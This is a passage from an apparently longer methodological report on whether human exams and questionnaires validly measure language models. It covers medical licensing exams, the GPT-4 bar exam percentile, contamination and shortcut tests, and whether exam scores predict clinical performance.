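The same researchers then tested the structure of the answers with a 60-statement questionnaire that measures five traits. People's answers fall into five groups, because someone who agrees with one statement about being sociable tends to agree with the others. To get varied answers, the researchers told each of the three models to respond as 100 invented characters. None of the models produced the five groups. Yet GPT-4 scored higher than people (0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.87) on Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how consistently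 respondents answer the statements for one trait. A tester who checked only that figure would have concluded that the questionnaire worked at least as well on GPT-4 as on people.

Sühr and colleagues (2026) give the example of the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure a trait called open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the statement's loading on this trait was 0.60, so the trait explained 0.60² = 36% of the variation in answers. Over 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%.

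That comparison is less damaging than it looks. The 470 people differed in how open-minded they were, but the 100 runs came from one model with the same instructions, and it gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 statements. Even if GPT-4 had a perfectly stable personality, the differences between runs would be only noise and the loadings would be low. The experiment with invented characters avoids this problem, but it tests how well a model imitates a variety of people, not whether it has a personality of its own.

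Later results are mixed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models answering workplace surveys in place of people, found that the models' answers preserved the structure of a work-performance questionnaire. For work engagement, however, 10 of 37 models were no closer to the human structure than chance, although their raw similarity figures looked respectable. Researchers therefore have to check whether each questionnaire transfers to each model.

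*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to the whole approach, calling the use of invariance tests to judge models' capability "both trivial and irrelevant". It argues that questionnaires often fail these tests between human cultures, so failing one can't show that a model lacks a human-like psychology. It is right about that, but careful psychologists stop comparing two cultures' average scores when a questionnaire fails between them, and the same caution makes sense when comparing models with people.

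### Difficulty in four Spanish exams

The most detailed comparison of question difficulty for models and health professionals is the October 2026 study by García-Hidalgo and colleagues. They gave the four Spanish entrance exams to six versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude, each with a neutral prompt and with a prompt to act as an expert, making 12 configurations. The best configuration got 94.8% of the 839 questions right.

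For 828 of the questions, they could compare the share of candidates who answered correctly (item facility) with the share of the 12 configurations that did. These shares averaged 62.5% for candidates and 93.2% for configurations. Their rank correlation was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45), where 1 would mean that models and people put the questions in the same order of difficulty. The correlation ranged from 0.30 in medicine to 0.49 in psychology. How hard people found a question was therefore of some use in predicting models' errors. The configurations answered 72% of the hardest tenth of questions correctly and all of the easiest tenth.

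#### How much the ceiling explains

A correlation of 0.40 would be hard to interpret by itself, because the models were so close to full marks. Of the 828 questions, 668 were answered correctly by all 12 configurations. Those questions tie for easiest among the models, however much their difficulty varied for candidates. Such ties lower the correlation even if models and people share a scale of difficulty.

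To allow for this, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated models for which the same questions were hard as for people, but whose ability was higher by the same amount on every question. Suppose the advantage is 3 on the Rasch scale. A model would then have a 95% chance of correctly answering a question that half of candidates get right, and an 87% chance on one that a quarter get right. If the models' errors are independent, all 12 configurations will get the first question right 56% of the time and the second 19% of the time. Shared difficulty would thus produce many perfect results on hard questions, but the number would be limited.

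| | Simulation | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between human and model facility | 0.63 (range 0.59 to 0.66) | 0.40 |
| Questions under half of candidates got right and all 12 configurations did | 51 (range 40 to 63) | 147 |
| Questions at least 80% of candidates got right and under half the configurations did | about 0 | 0 |

None of the 2,000 simulations gave a correlation as low as 0.40, so the ceiling explains only part of the mismatch. Models this strong would rarely fail easy questions even if they shared people's scale of difficulty exactly, so the last row does not show that models and people differ in one direction only. Still, on these exams the models did not fail in the way the chatbots failed the easy chemistry questions.

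The simulation rules out the explanation that models have the same advantage on every question, but other explanations based on a single ability remain possible. The 12 configurations also come from only two companies, and related models tend to miss the same questions, so their results give a noisier measure of difficulty than those of 12 unrelated test-takers would. This could account for some of the remaining gap.

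A test of invariance compares people and models of equal ability, which requires each candidate's full set of answers. García-Hidalgo and colleagues had only the totals for each question, so they don't call their study a test of invariance. They also ran each configuration once, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for changes in a model's answers from one run to the next. This matters because in 2023 ChatGPT switched between right and wrong on about a fifth of questions when asked three times.

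#### Wrong answers, pictures and prompts

Models can also differ from people in which wrong answers they choose, but the study found no sign that the models made stranger mistakes than people. Of the models' 672 wrong answers, 63.7% were the wrong option most popular with candidates. Choosing at random among three wrong options would give 33%, while choosing them in proportion to their popularity with candidates would give 64.9%, a difference from the observed figure that is well within chance. These results don't show that models and people went wrong for the same reasons, such as shared misconceptions, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

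On 147 questions (not the same 147 as in the table, though 77 are in both sets), more candidates chose a particular wrong answer than the right one. Candidates got 24% of these questions right. The configurations got 80% of them right, compared with 96% of the other questions. So questions that mislead people were also harder for the models, but the effect was much smaller. The models also stated somewhat lower confidence on questions where candidates disagreed.

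The models did worse on questions with pictures, especially in nursing and pharmacy, where they got only the text. They still answered 71% of those questions correctly, compared with 90% of the picture questions on the medical exam, where they could see the pictures. This suggests that many of the nursing and pharmacy questions could be answered without the pictures, though each figure comes from only 24 questions.

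There was no sign that telling a model to be an expert moved its pattern of difficulty closer to people's, as might happen if the prompt made it work more like an expert. The correlation with human difficulty was 0.40 for the six configurations with neutral prompts and 0.37 for the six with expert prompts. The expert prompt changed accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. The largest change was a gain of 0.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5, but that figure leaves out 11 answers the program couldn't read. If those answers were counted as wrong, the expert prompt would have done slightly worse than the neutral one.

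### Whether other subjects give the same answer

How closely models and people agree on which questions are hard varies a great deal between subjects. The agreement is strongest in algebra. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, gave college algebra questions to six models and found that difficulty estimates from GPT-3.5's answers correlated above 0.8 with those from students' answers. For graduate admissions questions, *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) found no clear drop in models' accuracy from the easier categories to the harder ones, although people's accuracy falls significantly.

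School subjects lie in between. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with students on over 1,000 questions in reading, American history and economics. It avoided part of the ceiling problem by recording the probability a model gave to the correct option, not just whether the model chose it. If a model answers two questions correctly, with probabilities of 99% and 60%, the lower probability suggests that the second question was harder for the model.

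Models and students agreed most on an intermediate-level English reading test, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.56, and most other correlations were weaker. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, some models were significantly more confident when the question was harder for children. Larger models did not agree with students any better than smaller ones, so there is no reason to assume the mismatch will disappear as models improve.

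Questions can also have roughly the same order of difficulty for models and people, yet nearly all be easier for models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a Brazilian study in which ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national exam. That is a serious problem for a test developer who wants to try out new questions on models instead of students. It is less of a problem for someone judging a model if the model's advantage is the same on every question, because that is just higher ability. An advantage that varies from question to question is a problem for them too.

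### Which people to compare a model with: GPT-4 and the bar exam

Even if a test works the same way for models and people, a percentile depends on which people are in the comparison group. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, the test for new lawyers in many American states, and put this at about the 90th percentile. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain where its figure came from.

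Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's reported percentile matched charts from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who take the exam in February are repeating it after failing in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. He recalculated the percentile against other groups of candidates.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
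|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row is calculated from the one above it. Martínez estimated that 62% of first-time candidates scored below 298 and that 31% scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Excluding the 31% who failed, (62 − 31)/(100 − 31) = 45% scored below 298. (His abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is his table's figure for a score of 300.) These are estimates because he had to assume that scores follow a bell curve and that first-time candidates' multiple-choice scores vary as much as all candidates' scores do.

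The researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Both sides agree on the multiple-choice score. When Martínez repeated that part, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, compared with 75.7% originally. He doubted the essay scores more, because the original graders had no official marking guide and no training in bar exam grading, and at first they knew which essays came from GPT-4.

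The prompt affected GPT-4's ranking about as much as the choice of people it was compared with. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right with a bare instruction to answer the question, and 79.5% with a detailed prompt that included worked examples. Those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates.

GPT-4's result was still not poor. It scored at the 45th percentile of those who passed, which means it outscored nearly half of a group of people qualified to practise law. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates. "The top 10%" made GPT-4 sound better than most lawyers, but a reader who learned only that this claim was inflated could easily underestimate the result.

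The right comparison group depends on the decision. A hospital that would otherwise have a pharmacist answer patients' questions should compare the model with pharmacists, not with everyone who sat the pharmacy exam. It should also check how the human score treats blank answers. The Spanish exams deduct a point for a wrong answer, so candidates leave some questions blank, which the models never did. The average candidate on the medical exam scored 65.3% if blanks count as wrong and 67.7% if they are left out.

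Even a well-chosen group of human candidates doesn't solve the problem of invariance. In the invented example, the model's 70% would put it in the middle of the human candidates, but that percentile wouldn't show that the model fails half of the easy questions.

### Whether a model is one test-taker or many

A test of invariance compares a group of people with a group of models, but researchers disagree about what counts as a group of models. Sühr and colleagues asked in 2023 whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population, with each answer coming from one of its members. Their 2026 paper still lists this as an open problem.

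One approach is to treat each model as an individual. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) does this explicitly, because people usually talk about models' test results this way. However, it is hard to find enough distinct models. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500, but Sühr and colleagues note that many are adaptations of the same few originals. Models can also differ from each other as much as they differ from people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models answered a 44-statement personality questionnaire on behalf of particular people, and 22 statements had significantly different loadings for DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. A finding about "language models" may therefore not hold for every model.

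Another approach is to treat repeated runs as separate test-takers, as Zeinfeld and colleagues did when they called their 20 runs per chatbot "artificial students". This makes data easy to collect, but it can make the results look much more certain than they are. Suppose three of the six chatbots always get a question right and the other three always get it wrong. The success rate is 50% whether we count runs or chatbots, but the standard error is 4.6 percentage points if we count the 120 runs as test-takers and 20 points if we count the six chatbots. The smaller error is correct for a claim about these six chatbots but far too small for a claim about chatbots in general.

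Runs of one model also vary less than students do. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos found that each model's scores fell in a narrow range, so no single model reproduced the spread of ability among college students. A mixture of several models came closer. Such a mixture is good enough for trying out new exam questions, but nobody can buy it as a product.

Säuberli and colleagues interpreted a model's answer probabilities in two ways. They first treated them as the answers of a whole class, so that 70% on the correct option stood for 70% of students getting it right. They then treated them as the answer probabilities of one imaginary student of average ability. Agreement with real students was weak either way, so the choice of interpretation doesn't seem to cause the mismatch.

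A hospital evaluating one model can avoid much of this dispute because it can treat that model as a single test-taker. It needs an exam with published human results for each question, such as the Spanish exams, and should run every question several times to see how consistent the model's answers are. It can then sort the questions into five bands, from easiest to hardest for people, and compare the model's accuracy in each band with that of people who got the same total score. If only averages for all candidates are available, it can use the Rasch formula to estimate how such people would score in each band.

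If the two sets of figures are close, forecasts based on human difficulty are reasonable for similar questions. If they are far apart, she should stop using the total as a forecast and measure the model separately on each kind of question the hospital expects to ask it, including those that seem too easy to test.

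## Ruling out other explanations for a high or low score

A model may answer 95% of an exam correctly because it knows a great deal of medicine or because it has seen the questions before. If it scores only 60%, it may know too little, or the tester's program may have misread its answers. A tester can find out which explanation is right by changing one thing about the exam at a time and checking whether the score moves.

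### Contamination and shortcuts

Contamination is a particular risk with public benchmarks, because developers train models on much of the internet. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) cites a search of Dolma, a public collection of training text, that found traces of 99.21% of the MedQA test questions. The search looked for shared runs of eight words, so it may have overcounted, because many exam questions contain a phrase like "man comes to the emergency department because of". A model can also train on a question without memorising the answer. Still, nobody can safely assume that a model hasn't seen MedQA questions, and hospitals usually can't check because companies rarely publish their training data.

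A shortcut is a cue that leads to the right answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) mentions image programs that recognised melanoma by the ruler in the photograph. In a multiple-choice exam, the cue might be that one option is more specific than the rest.

Testing a model on new questions reveals memorisation but not shortcuts, such as picking answers from patterns in how examiners write the options. A model that relies on those patterns may do just as well on next year's exam and fail only when a nurse asks it a question without listing options.

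### Unpublished questions

Cirkel and colleagues obtained 7,485 questions from the institute that runs Germany's medical licensing exams, which restricts access to them. On questions without pictures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.6% on the exam that students take after their second year and 98.9% on the one after their fifth. Students averaged 71% and 75%.

The restriction makes contamination less likely but doesn't rule it out. The questions date from 2019 to 2024, and earlier researchers found questions from these exams on study platforms, so copies could have reached the training data. The near-perfect scores on the 2026 Spanish exam are better evidence against contamination, because the models answered it two days after its release. Memorised questions therefore can't explain why the best models score close to 100%. They could still inflate a weaker model's score, or give one model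 a false lead over another on a public benchmark.

A tester who suspects contamination can compare a model's scores on old and new questions if people have also answered both sets. Suppose the model scores 90% on the old questions and 75% on the new ones. If people average 70% on both, the model has probably seen some of the old questions. If their average also falls by about 15 points, the new questions are simply harder.

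New questions don't stay new for long, so Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, offer a benchmark called MedEvalArena whose questions can be regenerated. But no human candidates have answered a freshly generated set, so nobody knows how hard it is for people. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, suggest that hospitals write questions from their own patient records, which would also make the test more like the hospital's work.

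### Shuffled options and reworded questions

Wen and colleagues tested three assumptions that examiners make about human candidates: that they apply knowledge instead of recalling a memorised answer, that they give the same answer when the wording changes, and that they notice when none of the options is right. They took 100 questions that the models had answered correctly, altered them, and counted how often each model still answered correctly. They tested five large models and three small ones on four medical benchmarks. The journal version, from December 2025, covers five benchmarks and reaches the same conclusions.

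The researchers shuffled the options to test for memorised answers. This is a fair test because the order makes no difference to someone who knows the answer. The large models kept most of their correct answers, but the small ones lost many of theirs, which suggests that these had memorised the letter of the right option. The researchers next added options from other questions until each question had 26. The large models without special training in step-by-step reasoning then lost some of their correct answers, and the small models again lost many more.

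To test the effect of wording, Wen and colleagues turned each question into a true-or-false question about one proposed answer. Most large models still recognised the right answer as true when the other options were listed. Without that list, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ, did substantially worse. The small models also got fewer answers right in the true-or-false version, but the drop was far smaller than after shuffling. Wen and colleagues conclude that the small models mostly had the knowledge, but the familiar exam format led them to repeat a memorised letter instead of using it. A fall after shuffling is therefore evidence that the original score was unreliable, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

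Changing drug names is a particularly useful way for a hospital to reword exam questions. Griot and colleagues cite a study in which swapping brand and generic names lowered models' performance by up to 10%. The swap should hardly affect a competent pharmacist, who knows both names.

A tester who alters only the questions a model got right will see its score on them fall somewhat even if the model has memorised nothing. Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and guesses the other 40, getting 10 of them right by luck. If the tester shuffles the options of the 70 correct questions, the model will guess again on those 10 and get 7 or 8 wrong, keeping about 89% of its correct answers. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions that several models had all answered correctly, which rarely happens by luck. A hospital testing one model can alter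 the whole exam, including the questions the model got wrong, so that new lucky guesses make up for lost ones. It should also repeat the unaltered exam to see how much the answers vary anyway.

### Removing the question

The most direct test for cues in the options is to show the model the options without the question. A model that relies on the question should then do no better than chance.

Griot and colleagues tested language models with an exam about an organ that doesn't exist. A doctor invented the "Glianorex" and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded this into textbooks and wrote 488 four-option questions based on them. The models answered the questions without seeing the textbooks and averaged 64%. Two doctors each scored 27% on 100 of the questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

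One model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% when given only the answer options. The options-only score was about 21 points above chance, and including the question text added another 24. Its written reasoning sometimes included the claim that highly specific answers are often correct in exams. The options it picked were not significantly longer than the others, so it wasn't just choosing the longest.

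These results don't measure how much of a real exam score comes from shortcuts. Language models wrote the questions and may have left cues that other models pick up more easily than people do. The two doctors rated the questions' quality at about 6.9 out of 7, so any such cues were not obvious to them. Some of DeepSeek's guesses also drew on real medicine. For example, it assumed that an invented autoimmune disease would behave like known ones, as a doctor might when faced with an unfamiliar disease.

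Guessing also matters much less for a near-perfect score than for one near the pass mark. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of g, then

score = k + (1 − k) × g

The table gives the share of answers a model would need to know to reach two different scores.

| Success rate when guessing | Share known if the score is 60% | Share known if the score is 95% |
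|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind guessing) | 47% | 93% |
| 46.5% (DeepSeek, options only) | 25% | 91% |
| 70% (DeepSeek, full questions) | 0% | 83% |

If a real exam were as easy to guess as the Glianorex exam, a model could reach 60% without knowing anything about the subject, but it would still need to know most of the answers to reach 95%. Guessing is therefore a much more plausible explanation for the early reports of ChatGPT passing with about 60% than for recent scores. This reasoning doesn't rule out contamination, because a memorised answer counts as known.

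### Removing or swapping the picture

A model may also answer questions about pictures without using the pictures. Gu (2025), a preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, tested for this with five-option questions based on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers selected questions that should be impossible to answer without the picture, so a model that isn't given the picture should score about 20%.

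| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the picture | 66.3% | 67.4% | 46.3% |
| Without the picture | 37.7% | 37.1% | 3.4% |
| Without the picture, options reordered | 32.0% | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Without the picture, all four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 17.1% | 2.3% |
| With the picture, all four wrong options replaced | 90.9% | 92.6% | 84.0% |

GPT-5 and Gemini scored well above chance without the picture. Their scores could be partly legitimate, since a patient's age and symptoms make some diagnoses more likely than others, and the study had no human group that answered without pictures. But if the models had worked out the diagnosis from the case description, they should still have preferred it after the researchers replaced the wrong options. Instead, their scores fell to about chance, which suggests that the original set of options had helped them. GPT-4o scored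 far below chance because it often refused to answer without the picture.

In another test, Gu's team swapped the picture for one that supported a different option, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu attributes such falls to memorised links between pictures and answers. However, the written case still described the original patient, so the text and the picture supported different answers. A careful doctor might trust the text, or ask whether someone had attached the wrong picture. GPT-5 also did much better than chance on the swapped pictures, so it must have used them at least some of the time.

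The researchers also read the models' explanations and found that the models sometimes justified correct answers with features that were not in the picture. A medical school that wants a model to teach students should check for this even if the model's score is excellent.

These models are now several generations old, and newer ones do better on pictures, but a gap remains. On the German second-year exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97.3% of the questions with pictures right, GPT-5.4 92.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 82.5%, while all three scored above 99% on the questions without pictures. Students' scores fell from 71% on questions without pictures to 64% on questions with them. Cirkel and colleagues calculate that the students' error rate was 1.24 times as high on questions with pictures, and Claude's was 23.5 times as high, partly because Claude made almost no errors on the other questions.

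A high score on questions with pictures doesn't prove that a newer model used the pictures, since models answered most of the picture questions on the Spanish nursing and pharmacy exams from the text alone. A hospital can check a current model in an afternoon by giving it the same questions with and without the pictures.

### Removing the right answer

In the best-known alteration, the tester replaces the right answer with "none of the above". *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this to 100 MedQA questions. A clinician checked each altered question and confirmed that "None of the other answers" was now correct for 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, then answered both versions of those 68 questions.

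| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 points |

The other three models fell by between 26 and 37 points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only two reasoning models, fell least. (The published margins of error are all multiples of 1/74, so they seem to come from a slightly different set of questions, but the falls themselves match the 68.)

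Wen and colleagues got a similar result with eight different models. All of them often failed to choose "None of the above" when it was correct. When the researchers left that option out and told the models to reply "None of the above" if no listed option was right, most did so less than 40% of the time.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. But the task has: in the original, a candidate only has to see that one option is better than the other three, while in the altered version she has to be confident that all three remaining options are wrong. If she correctly rejects each one 90% of the time, and her judgements are independent, she will get 0.9³ = 73% of the altered questions right, even though she could have scored close to 100% on the originals without memorising anything.

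The clinician found that "None of the other answers" was not the correct answer for 32 of the 100 questions, presumably because another option was acceptable. Wen and colleagues made the replacement by a fixed rule. If the same proportion of their questions had another acceptable answer, even a perfect candidate would choose "None of the above" only about 68% of the time. That is still well above 40%, so flawed questions probably don't explain the whole result.

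Neither team gave the altered questions to people, which would be the fairest check. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that people are also inconsistent with "none of the above", partly because of strategies they have learned for multiple-choice exams, but expect that people would do well on the altered questions. Their guess is reasonable, but without a human comparison group nobody can tell how much of a 16-point fall is specific to models.

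These experiments are better evidence of a specific weakness than of an inability to reason. The weakness matters in a hospital because a doctor may ask which of two drugs to prescribe when both would be dangerous, and a model that always picks one could harm the patient. A hospital that plans to use a model this way should test it on such questions, whether or not people also find them hard.

### Anthropocentric bias

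People often explain a model's failures as they would explain a person's. MCML (2026), a Munich research centre, describes a *Nature Health* study in which high-scoring medical models often failed under more realistic conditions. The centre compares the models to a student who excels in a quiet classroom but "freezes" in a chaotic emergency room. A student might freeze because of nerves, but a model that gives worse answers when a patient leaves out details must have some other problem.

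Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish two opposite mistakes. Anthropomorphic bias means attributing human qualities to a model without justification. Anthropocentric bias means judging a model by human standards without justification and refusing to recognise a real ability because it differs from ours.

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, its capacity to do the task under fair conditions. A student may perform well only because they cheated, or badly only because they panicked. The two argue that researchers readily accept that a model can score well without competence, but tend to treat a low score as proof that it lacks competence.

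They describe three things that can hide an ability.

- The test may require something extra. Hu and Frank (2024) checked whether models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities they gave to the two sentences than when the prompt asked which sentence was better and told the model to reply with 1 or 2. A medical exam can create the same problem by requiring an option letter, since a model may identify the right drug and then return the wrong letter.
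- The model may have too little room to work. Writing out intermediate steps does for a model roughly what pen and paper does for a person. Some models fail a hard question under a tight limit on these steps and answer it correctly when the limit is higher.
- Another process inside the model may interfere. Researchers found that a small network trained on a type of arithmetic had learned a general method, but memorised answers continued to disrupt its results until later in training. The small models in the shuffling experiment may have had a similar problem.

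Comparisons with people can also be unfair because people get more help. In one study of complicated nested sentences, people outperformed models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen (2024) added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's ability because its method differs from people's, a mistake they call mechanistic chauvinism. A program that adds correctly by an unfamiliar method can still add. This is a good reply to the complaint that medical models "only match patterns". A pattern that leads to the right diagnosis in new patients is useful even if a doctor would reason differently, whereas a cue that works only on exam options is a shortcut. A tester can distinguish the two by checking whether the method still works when the exam's format and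 wording change.

This argument is risky because it can be used to excuse any failure. Lewis and Mitchell challenged Taylor Webb's finding that models reason well by analogy, because the models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was reordered. Webb's team replied that the new version required counting, which the models did badly. Critics could answer that keeping track of positions is part of the task. Millière and Rathkopf accept such an excuse only if the extra demand is separate from the ability being tested and lowers performance. Someone who blames the format for a low score should therefore be able to raise the score by changing the format.

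A hospital may still need to count a low score against a model even when something other than a lack of medical knowledge explains it. The hospital can ignore the failure if the model can give the right dose but can't return it as a single letter, because nobody on a ward needs the letter. But if the hospital wants the model to read photographs of drug charts, misreading them counts in full, even if the model can otherwise give the right dose.

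### Checking a low score

The easiest check is to read a sample of the answers that the program marked wrong. Suppose one model gets 95% of the answers right but puts only 80% of those in a form the program can read, while another gets 80% right and puts 99% of those in the right form. The first will score 76% and the second 79%, so the hospital would choose the less accurate model. Testers should report unreadable answers separately, along with answers that name several options. Wen and colleagues marked answers that name several options as wrong, which is reasonable, but a model that often gives such answers has a different problem from one that confidently gives a single wrong answer.

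Refusals should also be counted separately from wrong answers. GPT-4o's 3.4%, the lowest score in the picture experiment, reflects its refusal to diagnose from a missing photograph, which is what a hospital would want. Gu's team also replaced one wrong option with "unknown", which was still marked wrong even though it would have been a sensible choice when the picture was missing. Where a wrong answer could hurt someone, the score should reward a model for declining to guess.

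The tester should also check exactly what the model received, including any pictures and the full list of options, and then raise the limit on output length. If the score is still low, the tester could add a few worked examples to the prompt, since people usually get practice questions before an exam. A prompt with such examples helped GPT-4 on the bar exam.

A tester who tries twenty prompts and reports only the best score will probably overrate the model, because some prompts do better by luck. To avoid this, the tester can choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another. When comparing models, the tester should also try the same number of prompts on each.

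| Suspicion | Test | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has seen the questions | Compare old public questions with new ones that people find equally hard | The model does much worse on the new ones |
| It has memorised option letters | Shuffle the options across the whole exam | The score falls by more than it varies when the unaltered exam is repeated |
| It depends on familiar wording | Reword the questions or swap brand and generic drug names | The score falls, but competent people's scores don't |
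| The options give away the answer | Delete the question and show only the options | The score stays well above chance |
| It doesn't use the pictures | Remove the pictures | The score hardly changes |
| It picks an option even when all are wrong | Replace the right answer with "none of the above", and have a clinician check each question | The model picks wrong options much more often than people do |
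| The program misreads its answers | Read a sample of the answers marked wrong | Many of them contain the right answer |
| Part of the question is missing | Inspect what the model received and supply what is missing | The score rises on the affected questions |
| It refuses instead of making mistakes | Count refusals separately | Refusals make up most of the lost marks |
| It has too little room to work | Raise the limit on output length | Answers that were cut short or wrong become correct |
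| The instructions are unclear | Add worked examples, then test on fresh questions | The score rises on the fresh questions |
| It lacks the knowledge | Fix the problems above and ask in several formats | It gives wrong answers in every format |

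## Checking whether exam scores predict performance on the job

Even after a tester has ruled out contamination, shortcuts and technical faults, an exam score shows only how well a model answers exam questions, but the hospital wants to know how well the model will answer patients' questions about their medicines. Kane's extrapolation step therefore requires evidence of predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts performance on the real task.

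### How to test for predictive validity

For people, researchers compare exam scores with how the candidates later perform on the job, as in the study of physicians' USMLE scores and patient deaths. The equivalent for models is to test several of them on both the exam and the real task, and see whether those that score higher on the exam also do better on the task.

Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on an exam and give safe answers to 50%, 55% and 60% of real patients' questions. The exam ranks the models in the right order, but a manager who expected the top model to answer 90% of questions safely would be badly wrong. From these results, she can estimate that a new model scoring 95% on the exam would answer about 65% of patients' questions safely.

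The method needs a lot of models. If the correlation between exam scores and job performance is 0.5 among seven models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the exam might predict job performance very well or not at all. With 30 models, the interval is about 0.2 to 0.7. The models' exam scores also have to differ, which is a problem now that the best models all score close to 99%.

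### Exam questions matched to patient records

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, checked MedQA against the records of a large academic medical centre. They used questions whose right answer was a drug or a diagnosis, and for each one they found ten notes in which a doctor had given the same answer in the assessment and plan section. They then tested whether models could reach the doctor's decision in those cases without a list of options.

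| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases matched to questions it got right | Real cases matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

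The last column is not in the paper but follows from the others. JSL MedLlama, for example, got 61% of the questions right, so

0.37 = 0.61 × 0.49 + 0.39 × x

which gives x = 0.18.

Every model did worse on the real cases than on the exam. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two "modest", but across these seven models it is about −0.06, which is close to zero. With so few models, the confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, so this result doesn't show that the exam is useless. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which may explain its poor result there. Its 71% on MedQA is also well below the 86% reported elsewhere.

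The last two columns are more favourable to the exam. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy was 45% on cases matched to questions the model got right and 23% on cases matched to questions it got wrong. A right answer was therefore a fairly good sign that the model could handle the same drug or diagnosis in a real patient, though part of this may be because common conditions are easier in both settings. Alaa and colleagues concluded that a right answer added little, but they compared accuracy on cases matched to right answers with accuracy on all cases. Because "all cases" includes the ones matched to right answers, this comparison makes the difference look smaller.

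The low accuracy on real cases may also have causes other than a lack of skill. A patient's notes can support several reasonable decisions, of which the doctor made only one. Alaa and colleagues accept that matching cases by answer may not be the best way to find similar ones. They also found that real notes contain many more medical concepts than exam questions, whose writers include only what a candidate needs. In addition, they found that MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment.

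They suggest that hospitals repeat this kind of check on their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. Each hospital would learn how well a public exam predicts performance on its own patients, and hospitals could pool their results to cover more than seven models.

### Benchmarks built on clinical tasks

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. Of these, 21 tested knowledge, 15 tested practice and three tested both. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on USMLE-style exams but only 45% to 69% on the practical benchmarks. The reviewers concluded that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies" for clinical readiness, and that using these models without human oversight is not currently justified.

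The gap is hard to interpret because the two ranges come from tests that are scored differently. HealthBench graders mark each reply against a list of points written by physicians, so the best result, 60%, is a share of the available marks. The best result on MedAgentBench was about 70%, and there the model completes tasks in a simulated record system, such as ordering a test. Neither result is equivalent to the same percentage on a multiple-choice exam.

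A low percentage can also mean that the test is hard for everyone. In one set of five cases about managing patients' treatment, physicians scored a median of 34%, and few would conclude that they were unfit to practise. Without human scores on the practical benchmarks, we can't tell whether a model's score of 60% is better or worse than a doctor's.

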